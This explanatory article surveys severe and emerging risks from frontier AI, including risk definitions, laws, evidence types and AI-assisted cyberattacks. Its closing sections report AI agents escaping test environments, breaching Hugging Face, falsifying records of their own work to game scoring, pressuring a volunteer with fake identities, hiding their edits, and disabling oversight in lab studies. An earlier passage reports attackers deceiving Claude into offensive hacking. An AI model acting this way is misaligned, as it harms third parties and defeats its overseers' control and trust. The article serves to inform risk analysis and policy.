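# Severe but undocumented risks from frontier general-purpose AI

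## What emerging risks are

Emerging risks are risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), meaning from the most capable AI systems that can do many kinds of work. Some already cause recorded harm, as when criminals use these systems for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented. Others, such as AI help with a biological attack that kills thousands of people, would be severe but have caused no recorded harm on that scale. The term took on this meaning in February 2026, when the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) made emerging risks its subject. The report is a review of the science that governments requested after a summit in 2023.

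### General-purpose AI and its frontier

A general-purpose AI system can write text, produce images, program a computer and answer chemistry questions, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Developers build a general-purpose system by training a model, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, on enormous amounts of text, images or other data. The model learns patterns from the data, so developers do not need to write rules for each task. Developers then train it further for particular uses. Well-known model families include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

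The frontier is the most capable group of these systems at a given time, and it advances quickly. Using evidence from 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents, systems that act on a computer with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December 2026, agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, the landmark of 2025 was a gold-medal performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. AI has since proved famous open conjectures. Yet these systems still fail at some work that looks easier.

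### From Bletchley to the second report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, attended by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments acknowledged concerns about AI in daily life, including fairness, privacy and accountability, but said that frontier AI posed "particular safety risks". They worried about deliberate misuse and about AI that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration contains no example of such a catastrophe. The governments were concerned because the models' capabilities were not fully understood and were therefore hard to predict.

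They also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. It was the work of 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies). The experts described what general-purpose AI could do, what risks came with it and which techniques might reduce them, but they recommended no policies. They covered thirteen kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to copyright infringement.

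The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers eight risks. Bengio and colleagues added the effect of AI on human autonomy and dropped bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. They dropped these topics because other bodies, notably the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, were already studying them or about to, and because a review of the science could help most where understanding was thinnest. They did not call the omitted harms minor. The least understood risks are also where governments most acutely face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may arrive too late.

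Emerging risks are defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so despite the name, they can include risks that have already caused harm. Bengio and colleagues distinguish documented risks, which have already caused recorded harm attributable to AI, from uncertain risks, which could be severe but have no documented harm at that scale. The eight areas are divided differently, by how the harm comes about.

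| How the harm comes about | Risk area | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Scams, fraud, blackmail, intimate images without consent |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Use of AI to change people's beliefs |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Finding software flaws, writing malicious code |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | Help with developing such weapons |
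| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | Invented information, faulty code, misleading advice |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | Automation of work, effects on jobs and wages |
| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | Weakened critical thinking, excessive trust in AI, reliance on AI companions |

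The definition fits some rows better than others. The risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon clearly depends on how capable the best models are. But Bengio and colleagues' glossary says systemic risks come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society "rather than directly from AI capabilities", which doesn't fit well with a category they define by the frontier of capabilities. Risks also remain after the frontier moves on, because a model that was among the best in 2024 can still do whatever it could do then, even though it is ordinary two years later.

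Dates matter for the same reason. The experts finished writing the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach, and that readers should bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The 2026 edition has the same weakness but no such note about later developments. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 its picture of the frontier is a year old and some of its judgements are out of date, including the one about the half-hour programming task. Its statement that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control also predates the incidents of 2026, so it can't be relied on as a description of today's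 systems. The definitions and the list of areas have aged much better than the assessments.

### Likelihood, severity and uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and European law uses almost the same wording. This is narrower than the everyday sense of anything that might go wrong. Likelihood is the probability of the harm over a given period and under given conditions. Severity is how bad the harm would be, measured by deaths, injuries, money or the difficulty of undoing the damage. A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm, such as the release of a pathogen, whatever its probability.

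The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, though neither definition prescribes this. Suppose one accident has a 1 in 10 chance of happening this year and would cost $1 million, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $100,000 in both cases. But if nobody knows the second probability, and reasonable estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from that accident ranges from $1 million to $10,000. People could agree on its severity and still not know whether a precaution that costs $200,000 a year is worthwhile.

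How well people can know a likelihood depends on the kind of event. The classic account of this difference, *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* by the American economist Frank Knight (1921), reserves the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, by calculation or from the statistics of past cases. For example, no one can tell whether a particular house will burn this year, but a fire insurer with records of many thousands of houses knows roughly how many will, and can spread the loss over all the owners as a regular cost. The insurer knows the base rate, which is the frequency of an event in comparable past cases.

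Knight used "uncertainty" for situations where there is no group of similar cases from which to work out a probability. One of his examples was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can calculate some of the figures, but the outcome depends on his own firm and market at that moment, and too few decisions are similar enough to be worth counting. He will still estimate the odds, and may even express them as a fraction. Knight accepted such estimates, since most of life depends on them, but he objected to treating the manufacturer's fraction like an insurer's, which is based on a record of past cases.

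Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. No event is completely unlike all others, so anyone willing to group cases loosely enough can produce some statistics, though they may be worthless. He also saw that measuring a chance helps most when cases keep coming, because gains in some offset losses in others. He thought sensible people hardly ever treat a decision as completely isolated unless a whole fortune or a life is at stake. The catastrophes that the governments at Bletchley had in mind look more like these isolated cases than like house fires.

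Knight would have considered "uncertain risk" a contradiction in terms, but AI policy uses "risk" in its broad sense, to mean probability and severity together, whether or not anyone can measure the probability. An uncertain risk is one whose likelihood people have to judge, much as the manufacturer judges his factory.

### Severe risk in European and Californian law

Legislators have had to define severe AI risks before they happen, and two laws already in force do so differently. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "systemic risk" in a different sense from the *International AI Safety Report*. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market,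 either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from one product or company to the next.

So the European definition covers reasonably foreseeable effects, even if no harm has occurred yet. It is also broad. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, mentions chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and failures of control. It also mentions bias, disinformation and harm to privacy, some of which the 2026 scientific review left out. According to the European Commission, the definitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Parliament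 and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (June 2026), a package of amendments, changes other definitions in the same article but not this one.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires certain developers of large frontier models to disclose how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The wording of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI legislation, is much more concrete than the European text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion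 in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

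The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition considerably. Job losses don't count, and neither do large numbers of small frauds, even if the total harm is large. The legislature also excluded risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. That exclusion follows the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

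California's definition, like the European one, requires no past harm. Each law has a separate term for events that have already occurred: "serious incident" in the EU, and "critical safety incident" in California, which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. California put figures on severity, 50 people or $1 billion, but neither legislature put a figure on likelihood. Both definitions use the word "foreseeable" instead, leaving developers, regulators and eventually courts to decide how an event without precedent can be foreseen.

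## How uncertain risks differ from documented ones

Documented and uncertain risks differ in the kind of evidence available. There can be evidence about an event that has never happened, but it can't come from past cases. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on emerging risks uneven. Researchers have solid observations of some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For others, especially those that depend on capabilities AI has yet to acquire, they have theoretical analysis, modelling exercises and laboratory studies.

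A risk counts as documented if the harm has already happened and someone has recorded it, so uncertain risks are not necessarily less likely than documented ones. Small, frequent harms build up a record within months. A catastrophe that strikes once in several decades on average would usually not occur in the first few years, so its record would be as empty as that of a catastrophe that could never happen. The law sometimes limits the evidence too, because researchers who test whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons may break security laws or the treaties against those weapons. An empty record doesn't make a risk likely either, so its likelihood has to be estimated separately.

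### From argument to measurement

Evidence about an AI risk takes roughly six forms, which run from pure reasoning to counts of actual harm.

In a theoretical argument, researchers infer what AI systems could do from how they work. For example, someone who tampers with a model's training could give it a hidden objective, a goal that covertly guides its behaviour after release. Some researchers argue that more capable models would pursue such goals in more sophisticated ways, and that the goals would be hard to detect. Others expect ordinary security measures to keep tamperers out. Past cases can't settle this disagreement, but critics can still check each step of the argument.

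In the laboratory, researchers have already trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, as Bengio and colleagues report. This shows that one of the steps works, but not whether an outsider could get into a real company's training process and do the same without anyone noticing.

Controlled studies compare people who have AI, or see its output, with people who don't. Uplift studies in biology work this way, as do experiments on persuasion, which have found that AI-generated text can change beliefs as much as human-written text. One persuasion study estimated that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. These experiments measure effects on real people, but under conditions the researchers chose. Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues found some use of AI for manipulation, but it was not yet widespread.

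A near miss is a real-world event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google believed that the attacker had developed it with AI and planned to use it on a wide scale. Its analysts found the exploit first, which may have prevented the attack. Near misses usually involve this uncertainty, because nobody can observe harm that didn't happen.

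Harm is attributed when people have suffered a loss and investigators have traced it to AI. In September 2026 the security firm Gambit described a campaign in which an attacker left much of the work to three AI agents. One searched websites for flaws, another tried to exploit them, and the third coordinated the operation and chose what to do next. The attacker placed card-stealing code on at least 119 websites and took the details of more than 600,000 valid bank cards from two companies, according to Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

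Measured prevalence is the fullest form of documentation because it gives the frequency of a harm in a known population, which an insurer would want to know. Very little such data exists for AI risks. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, yet they found only limited systematic data on how common or serious these harms are. In computer security, Google's count of zero-day flaws that attackers exploited is close to a prevalence measure, but it covers all attackers, with or without AI. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the count averaged eight a month in 2025 and eleven a month in early 2026, and reached 22 in August 2026.

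Some of these forms of evidence are closer to harm in ordinary life than others, but the closer evidence is not always more reliable. A laboratory result that several teams have reproduced can be more reliable than a single press report of an attack. The evidence for a risk can also improve quickly. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a February interview, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". These included early signs of deception and cheating by AI models, for which he now saw empirical evidence.

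### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Governments that want to record AI harms need common definitions. The OECD published a set in 2024, after more than 18 months of discussion among its experts and member governments. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

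- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition includes psychological harm under health and financial loss under property. Misuse counts as use, so a fraud committed with a chatbot is an AI incident even if the chatbot worked exactly as its developer intended. Perset and Aranda add two narrower categories for more severe events. A serious AI incident involves, for example, a death or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

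An AI hazard has the same definition as an incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" the harm. Perset and Aranda count as hazards both near misses, which are events that could have led to an incident, and AI-related risks that could lead to one. The category therefore includes very different evidence, such as the attack that Google may have stopped and, if the harm is plausible, the prospect that someone will plant a hidden objective in a model. Anyone estimating likelihood should keep the two apart, because a near miss has a date and a cause, and investigators can find out which safeguard stopped it and whether that safeguard would work again.

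An event can also be both an incident and a hazard. An intruder who steals patient records from a hospital causes an incident. If the same access would have let the intruder shut down intensive care, the break-in is also a serious hazard. The escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026 are hard to classify for the same reason, because they did less harm than people feared they could.

### How cyberattacks became a documented risk

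When the governments at Bletchley singled out cybersecurity in November 2023, they could cite few cases of AI being used in attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or probably did, lists five for that year, all deceptions using faked faces or voices. The number has since grown quickly, and so has the share in which AI carried out some or all of the attack itself rather than only helping a person.

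| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks that AI partly or wholly carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The tracker's maintainers warn that they count published reports, which cover only what people noticed. Some of the growth may therefore come from closer attention. Changes in attackers' use of AI are easier to trace, through the findings of companies that investigated the attackers.

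By the start of 2025, Google's analysts had seen groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran use its Gemini model to fix code, research software flaws and draft deceptive emails. According to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, these groups mostly failed to get past the model's safeguards or gain new offensive capabilities.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attacks aimed at about 30 organisations by a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored. By September 2025 the group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude then spent one to four hours mapping a target's network, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing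 the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group got into a handful of the organisations. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, which held the group back because people had to check what it reported.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware that used AI to change its own behaviour during real attacks. But Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, knew of no attack that AI had run from start to finish. On 4 February 2026, the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, wrote that it knew of no AI-aided cyberattacks on French targets.

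The campaigns of mid-2026 were larger. The security company CrowdStrike found four attackers who had left their AI systems exposed on the internet and let agents make decisions and run commands. One of them broke into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina and took medical records, according to the Japanese report *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (Mynavi News, 2026). Another broke into government bodies in two countries. The theft of 600,000 cards that Gambit uncovered was also under way that summer. In October, another operation used 44 AI agents to check at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, 16 of them in Japan, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The figure of 19 is not a count of break-ins.

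On 16 November 2026 Google reported the first case it had found of attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws with no human in the loop. It named their system exploit_agent. According to Otto, when a software maker publishes a fix, the system compares the code before and after, infers the flaw, and writes and launches an attack on sites that haven't yet installed the fix. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Journal de l'Économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé* (2026) contrasts this with ANSSI's statement nine months earlier. But Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* (2026) points out that Google published no figure for successful intrusions. Less harm has therefore been recorded from the most autonomous of these systems than from the card thefts, in which a person set the goals.

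The date when cyberattacks became a documented risk depends on the type of harm. The tracker's earliest confirmed entry, from August 2023, concerns loan applications that used deepfakes in Hong Kong. September 2025 is the better date for intrusions that AI mostly carried out. Anyone who took ANSSI's statement to mean that AI-aided attacks on France were unlikely would have been wrong within the year. This is only one case, and it stands out because the worry came true. A fair test would also need to include early worries about AI that did not come true.

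### Harm that would have happened anyway

It is also hard to decide which harm to attribute to AI, because attackers may use AI in crimes they would have committed without it. Only the additional harm caused by AI counts, so the idea of marginal risk applies to past harm as well as future harm.

It is easier to establish that attackers used AI than that AI affected the outcome. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades its 289 cases by the strength of the evidence that AI was used. In 146 cases, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator confirmed its use, with evidence such as the AI company's own logs or recovered prompts. In 110, a security firm or agency inferred it from traces such as the style of the code, and in 33 it is only suspected. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases. Even in a confirmed case, AI may have made no difference to the outcome.

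Suppose criminals would break into 1,000 companies in a year without AI. With AI, they break into 1,200 and use it in 900 of those attacks. A count of incidents involving AI would be 900, but AI's marginal effect is 200 more break-ins, plus any extra damage it allowed criminals to do in the other 1,000. Nobody can observe the year without AI, so the 1,000 is always an estimate.

Even statistics on real attacks can leave AI's contribution uncertain. Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. They judged that AI's contribution to this growth was limited and probably secondary to other factors, but thought it very likely that AI had contributed to the growth in deceptive emails and deepfakes. Better detection can also increase the number of recorded attacks. The problem remained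 in December 2026, when Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé wrote in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that one may know that AI helps with certain cyber tasks without being able to estimate how much it will increase the frequency or severity of attacks.

Individual cases can show more clearly what AI adds. The group that Anthropic caught was well resourced and relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. It would probably have spied on some of its targets without AI, which mainly gave it speed and reach. The least skilled of CrowdStrike's four attackers had limited basic knowledge of security, but still got into government and private systems by giving Claude Code 819 ready-made sets of instructions from a public repository. Without AI, those break-ins might well not have happened. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that AI agents may be turning basic intrusion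 into a commodity. Gambit calculated that the attacker in the card thefts paid an average of $25.46 in AI fees to examine a target, a price low enough to make it worthwhile to attack companies that would once have been too much trouble.

The size of the marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A new model may add a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI, but almost none compared with last year's models, which criminals can already use. If every developer measures its model against the previous ones, many small increases can add up to a large one that no single assessment shows. California's exclusion for publicly available information avoids this problem because it doesn't count other AI models as public sources.

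### Cases that don't fit neatly

Attackers have used AI to steal medical records, bank card details and government data, but nobody has recorded AI causing an infrastructure collapse, such as a long power failure across a region. The labels "documented" and "uncertain" therefore apply to cyberattack harms of a given severity, not to cyberattack as a whole. The documented thefts are somewhat relevant to the more severe harms, because an attack on a power grid would also begin with finding a flaw and breaking in. But the attackers would then have to disable many systems at once and keep them from recovering, and a theft of card details is no evidence that they could.

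Informed people disagree about how far off that ability is. Nicholas Butts, Microsoft's director of AI and cybersecurity policy, told NDTV that attackers still exploit years-old flaws because doing so is easy and reliable, and that the state-linked groups experimenting with AI were "still far away from the best humans". Google's analysts expected in November 2026 that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would arrive within three to six months, according to Journal de l'Économie. Neither these statements nor the record of thefts can show how often infrastructure will fail.

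A series of failures in November 2026 showed how easily people can blame AI for harm it may not have caused. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and office tools went down worldwide. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide ground stop of US flights in 25 years, at more than four hours. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and the next day Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had problems. AI became the "chief suspect", according to The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* But the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft also said AI did not cause its outage.

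There is an indirect connection. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were rushing to fix them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not come back up as expected after these repairs. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. The Week relayed a newspaper's claim that repairs to flaws found by AI had caused most of the failures, but the companies' brief explanations don't confirm it. Microsoft, for example, partly blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, without saying what the fix was for.

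If Clayton is right, the NSA outage could arguably count as an AI incident under the OECD definition, which includes harm that AI causes indirectly. It is a weaker example of marginal harm, because the flaws in PHP existed before AI helped to find them, and an attacker might have found them first and done more damage. There is no evidence that would justify recording the other outages as AI harm. They do show that several important services can fail within a week from ordinary causes, which is relevant to estimating how bad a deliberate attack could be.

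Concentration of power, by contrast, may never appear in a record of incidents. In the Transformer interview, Bengio worried that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and that politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power against their opponents. He thought these dangers got too little attention. The 2026 scientific review he chaired left out market concentration, but it does discuss one way power could become concentrated. Some researchers fear that tampering could give an individual or a small group covert influence over highly capable models. The evidence for that is still limited to theoretical argument and simple laboratory demonstrations.

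The OECD's wording might cover such a harm, because it includes a "circumstance or series of events" and harm to communities, but recording the harm would be harder. *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's website, explains that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers its cases from publicly available sources. The monitor therefore depends on someone noticing an event and publishing it. A slow shift of power has no obvious date, and each step may be legal. A government that had used AI to silence its opponents could also prevent anyone from publishing the evidence. Researchers could track market shares, or how often courts still rule against a government, but these change for many reasons, and AI's effect would be even harder to isolate than it is in the statistics on cyberattacks.

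## Loss of control after the incidents of 2026

Nobody had recorded a loss of control when Bengio and colleagues published their review in February 2026. They reserved the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts believe this could end in human extinction. Others consider that implausible, because they think AI will never gain the necessary abilities or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for a loss of control. They called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

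In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's servers. Later that month, agents under test at a British government institute tried to trick members of the public into running malicious code.

### Capability, propensity and environment

According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, have a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and are deployed where they have the opportunity to do so.

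The relevant capabilities include hiding activity from overseers, carrying out long plans in complex environments and evading attempts to shut a system down. At the start of 2026, the evidence for them came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. At least one model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a model) to a new server. But agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out computing power. The length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this part of the assessment was likely to become outdated first.

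A harmful propensity could come from someone deliberately directing a system to escape control. The more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend, which can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment, AI systems given feedback on their answers became better at convincing people that the answers were right, but the answers were not right more often. In another, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

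The same model can do far more damage in some environments than in others. Bengio and colleagues point to how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access (such as the internet or cloud computing), and what it has permission to do (such as run code or make payments). An agent that manages cloud servers has many more opportunities to cause damage than a customer service chatbot.

Loss of control requires all of the conditions. As long as no system had escaped control, nobody could tell which condition was missing or how far it was from being met.

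### The breach of Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack. In one test, ExploitGym, agents try to exploit software flaws inside an environment that is supposed to have no direct internet connection. OpenAI switches off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would hide what a model can do. In July 2026 it ran this test on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, and on an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, caused most of what followed.

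According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the controls and reached the public internet starting on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

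Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The figures are approximate because there was so much data that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed.

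The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) first explained the break-in as an attempt to get the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main purpose was to find out how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They could work out the answer the scorer checked for, but their reasoning showed that they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had built no such safeguard. The agents still looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications.

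The damage was modest for an intrusion this deep. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models or software. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an article by the security company Recorded Future, says the only customer content affected was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. OpenAI found that the agents also used four accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

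Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, through a system that uses AI to sort security alerts. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The following day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI published its account on 21 July.

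OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting internet access that OpenAI had forbidden. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline, made repairs and allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate and were reaching the internet again. The leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

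### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a simulated hacking challenge, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

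Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people. Another agent left public notes offering to collaborate and explaining how to use the accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

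On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from one of its systems. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI had no dedicated system for monitoring the tests as they ran.

AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. A human reviewer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI considered the margin between success and failure narrow in several cases because it depended on people being vigilant. Under the OECD's definitions, the British case was a near miss, whereas the breach of Hugging Face was an incident because the company lost data and had to repair its systems.

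### Counting incidents from posts on X

Both events happened in tests with some safeguards off. The Centre for Long Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. The Observatory collects reports of AI systems misbehaving, including in everyday use. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor that does not represent the organisation's official view. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that the total for the year had passed 1,600 by late August.

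The counts come from posts on X, so the Observatory believes they are too low. Most of the posts in 2026 came from software developers describing problems at work. The counts therefore cover people who use agents heavily and like to discuss them online much better than they cover, say, hospital staff or civil servants. Each post is also one person's account, often without the logs an investigator would need to tell a misaligned system from a badly worded request.

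The growth is harder to interpret than the total. No one knows how many tasks AI agents carried out in June or July, so the rate of misbehaviour could have fallen while the count doubled. Hugging Face and OpenAI also announced their incident in the second half of July, which may have made developers more likely to report odd behaviour. The published figures do not suggest a steady rise either. If June had a little over 150 incidents and July a little over 300, that leaves about 1,150 for the other months up to late August, or nearly 200 a month. Unless August was exceptional, June was a quiet month, so the increase in July looks larger compared with June than with the rest of the year.

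### Has loss of control been documented?

In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the breach of Hugging Face. The panel has 40 independent experts, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. The panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control more broadly than the review had, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The Observatory's counts are broader still.

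| Source | Loss of control means | Documented by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | Arguably, for some days in July 2026 |
| Loss of Control Observatory, as the OECD entry describes its counts | AI systems escape user control, lie, ignore instructions or act harmfully | Yes, more than 1,600 times |

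The breach of Hugging Face falls well short of the definition in the February review. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents because they were running on its own machines. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July they had shut down work involving that family of research models, apart from one version that they found and stopped on 29 July. This was expensive and disruptive, but OpenAI regained control within days.

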